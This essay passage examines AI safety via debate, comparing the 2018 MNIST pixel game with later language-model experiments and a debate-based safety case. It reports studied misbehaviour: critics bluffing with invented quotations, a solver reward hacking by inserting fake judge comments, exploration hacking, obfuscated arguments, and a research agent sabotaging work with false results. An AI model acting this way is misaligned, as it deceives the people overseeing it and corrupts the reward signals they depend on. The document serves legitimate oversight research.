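A network much like the 2018 judge classifies about 99% of digits correctly when it sees the whole image. The judge in the game therefore never has to follow an argument that is too hard for it, and almost anything that shows it more of the image will help. This makes debate look better than it should, because the debaters can succeed just by passing on information. But a person supervising a future AI system may have every line of a proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

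*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports what is probably the closest equivalent experiment in text. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text word for word and unverified if it did not. The verified quotations served the same purpose as the revealed pixels. Each question had two possible answers, and the table gives the percentage of questions that the judges answered correctly.

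| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about three fifths of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the text.

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether debate's gains depend on hiding information from the judge. They used nine sets of questions and hid an article from the judge in three of them. On those three, judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered without help, but no better than judges who had the article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

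A year later, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the gains had still not carried over to settings with little or no hidden information. Newer results are better but uneven. Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge, and a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in the three model pairings that benefited. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

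Nearly all of that gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and its score did not measurably change. This fits poorly with the complexity argument, in which debate gets its power from many alternating moves, because a solution followed by one criticism is about the shortest possible debate.

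They also found that debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to offer. In the 2018 pixel game, the debaters automatically had this advantage over the judge because they knew the true label of every picture.

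### Evidence is certain, tiny and free to check

Most statements in an argument, unlike pixels, take effort to interpret, verify and weigh. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues called the MNIST results promising but asked whether the central claim holds "outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements". They also asked whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception. The MNIST game can't answer either question, because its rules guarantee that every statement is true and its judge responds only to pixels.

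The judge can be certain of each revealed pixel, which helps the honest debater, but each pixel shows so little that the format can also hurt them. The honest debater can't explain that the liar's three pixels fit both digits, or use a black pixel to show that a stroke is missing.

The game also leaves out how a debate is supposed to reduce a large claim to a small one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can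 check.

Each of Alice's figures matters only because it supports a larger figure, and the judge makes one easy check at the end. A pixel debate consists entirely of easy checks, with no chain of claims leading to them. It therefore can't show whether debaters would find the right path through such a chain, or whether a judge could follow them.

Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with a realistic amount of computation. Both may know that the argument is wrong, but the honest debater can't point to the faulty step, so the dishonest one escapes defeat. This can't happen in the MNIST experiment, because the honest debater sees the whole image and no pixel is too complicated to understand.

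Evidence that is easy to check doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it. In one of the pairings that did not benefit from debate, Elasky and colleagues looked at how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. It did so in 67% to 82% of the cases they reviewed from the two forms of consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those where a critic had spoken. The judge had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

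A critic can learn to exploit this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In one set of runs, they weakened the judge further by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, regularly inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. It easily swayed the judge, even though the judge could see both the question and the solution. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software would have labelled an invented quotation unverified.

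Letting the solver reply made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver's answers more accurate. Rebuttals can therefore matter, at least when the judge can't do the checking alone and the critic has learned to exploit that weakness.

The evidence on Leike's second question, about persuasive debaters, is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by contrast, language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones when people had little confidence in their own view. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was a language model than when it was a person.

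These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, and Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. An opponent seems to be part of the explanation, and certified quotations may be another. Nobody has shown that persuasion favours the truth in a debate where checking takes everyone involved a lot of work.

### One agent has to lie

In the intended game, neither agent has to lie. Irving and colleagues designed it this way partly to avoid explicitly training an agent to deceive. The digit game assigns one agent to lie, which may make the judge's job harder because half of the pixels always come from an agent that wants the judge to be wrong. If both agents claimed the digit was a 5, neither would have a reason to mislead the judge about it.

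Assigning the roles guarantees that one debater knows the truth and argues for it. Two copies of the same AI system might share a mistake, and then neither would expose it. The honest debater's win rate leaves out cases where neither debater knows the right answer and argues for it.

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also let one agent choose which answer to defend. With no opponent, the judge believed the agent equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent still helped, because the judge then accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

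In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of training on deception more directly by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Later in training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver that had never received it.

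Irving and colleagues would predict this recovery in a game where honesty wins. But the solver recovered in the same way without a critic, so the effect isn't specific to debate. Wrong answers lost often enough with this judge that the solver learned to avoid them.

The critic moved in the opposite direction. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver failed to win. A critic with this reward gains by attacking even a correct solution, which puts it in much the same position as the assigned liar of 2018. In the original proposal, the second agent also states an answer and could win by giving the true one, so the problem may be less severe there.

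### The debaters search instead of learning

Searching on the test images with full access to the judge probably helps the liar more than the honest debater. The liar needs to find unusual combinations of pixels that the judge misreads in one particular image, and a general rule for finding them is hard to learn. The honest debater can often rely on strokes that most examples of the digit share.

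However, using search makes the proposal as a whole look better, because it leaves out training. Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle. Both agents would become honest, stop encountering lies and forget how to refute them, and then one agent would return to lying and win for a while. A search that starts afresh with every move has no learned skills to forget, and it carries over no learned behavior, good or bad, from one picture to the next.

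The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows what can happen when the players do learn. They compared debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training that used the true answers. As in 2018, the judge stayed fixed throughout. The solver's best accuracy on problems kept out of training was as follows:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
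| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods, or only about two percentage points. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problems. It began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution.

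With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters because debate is meant for tasks without known answers, where nobody could use accuracy to decide when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also played earlier versions of the solver and critic against later ones and found no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

The result depended on limiting how much the critic could say. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The digit game had such a rule from the beginning. Each debater reveals exactly two or three pixels, so neither can win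 by revealing more.

### The judge has no opinions of its own

The 2018 judge was trained on 60,000 correctly labelled digits. Its training on random pixels was a weakness, but it had no stake in the answer and started each debate without a fixed view of which digit the image showed. Human judges often start out convinced of a wrong answer. There may also be no correct labels to train them with on the questions that debate is meant to answer.

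Irving and colleagues call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They see a particular danger in short debates. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may never go back to establish them.

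Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with access to the right answer or to any hidden text.

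Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing, because with 507 people spread over five experiments, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias. Carro and colleagues tried a weighted vote among human judges, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Language-model judges gained less consistently. With no false belief planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Voting and discussion among several models brought no significant improvement.

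People also respond to how a debater presents the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories, using only facts from the story as instructed. When one side used techniques such as padding or jargon, human judges moved towards that side, whether or not it had named the real culprit. The effect persisted even though the opponent could reply. The digit game could not have revealed this weakness, even with a human judge, because debaters cannot vary the style in which they present a pixel.

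Some judges may find it hard to follow an argument between opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step and try to reach a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The 2018 judge did not have to follow an argument, because it received all the pixels at once after the game ended.

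### There are ten possible answers, one of them right

Every MNIST image has one correct label from a known list of ten digits, so a dishonest debater has only nine false answers to choose from, and none of them is nearly true. On an open question, the dishonest debater could choose from far more answers and pick one that is right except for a detail that matters. The honest debater's advantage may therefore be larger on MNIST than it would be on open questions.

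The toy setting also removes the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and evaluating one, which proposals like debate depend on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* assumes that evaluation is easier for many tasks, but it mentions yes-or-no questions as an exception. If there are only two possible answers, checking one is as hard as finding the right one. Having ten possible digits helps little, because a judge that can reliably tell whether a picture shows any given digit can also name the digit without help.

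Longer answers are easier to judge than to produce. Elasky and colleagues found that their stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but scored 76% to 91% when judging proposed solutions. But this gap was not enough to make debate work, since it was also large in the two pairings where debate failed.

Many of the text experiments had fewer possible answers than the digit game. Khan and colleagues used the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and Kenton and colleagues also reduced every question in their 2024 study to two options. Elasky and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in their 2026 training study, let the first model write its own solution, so the number of possible answers was practically unlimited. Each solution was still either right or wrong, and could be checked against a set of tests or a reference answer.

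Having a single right answer can even make a debate less useful. In the mathematics study, the judge had to decide whether the solver's final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A critic might find a real mistake in a solution that still ends with the right number. The judge would then have to solve the problem on its own to reach the correct verdict, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

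These experiments leave questions without an agreed answer largely untested. One example is the debate over whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali, where people could weigh cost and sunshine differently without anyone being wrong. If judges disagree about what counts as the better answer, the rate at which the honest debater wins has no clear meaning.

### What a safety case would also need

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and its argument then rests on four claims:

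1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use, because the company keeps training it.
4. In this setting, an agent would need many wrong actions to cause unacceptable harm.

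The digit experiment is mainly relevant to the second claim. The first claim requires training to reach an equilibrium, but the experiment uses search to approximate that equilibrium. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the last two claims.

The sketch also assumes, among other things, that the agent explores its options properly during training. An agent might avoid a high-reward strategy because it doesn't want training to reinforce that strategy. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They know of no reliable way to rule it out and describe this as a major gap. Tree search doesn't have this problem because it uses a fixed formula to choose which moves to try.

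Another assumption is that the debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments from winning. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on a newer form of debate in which one agent divides a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. This form of debate requires stability, meaning that small changes in those probabilities must not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that this holds for the questions they care about.

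They also assume that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic errors would let the agent learn which falsehoods succeed. The 2018 judge already made systematic errors, as the cluster of successful lies about 8s and 9s showed. With digits, anyone can find the pattern by comparing the verdicts with the labels. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges on questions with known answers, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers aren't known. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't think anyone could make a strong argument from their sketch with current techniques.
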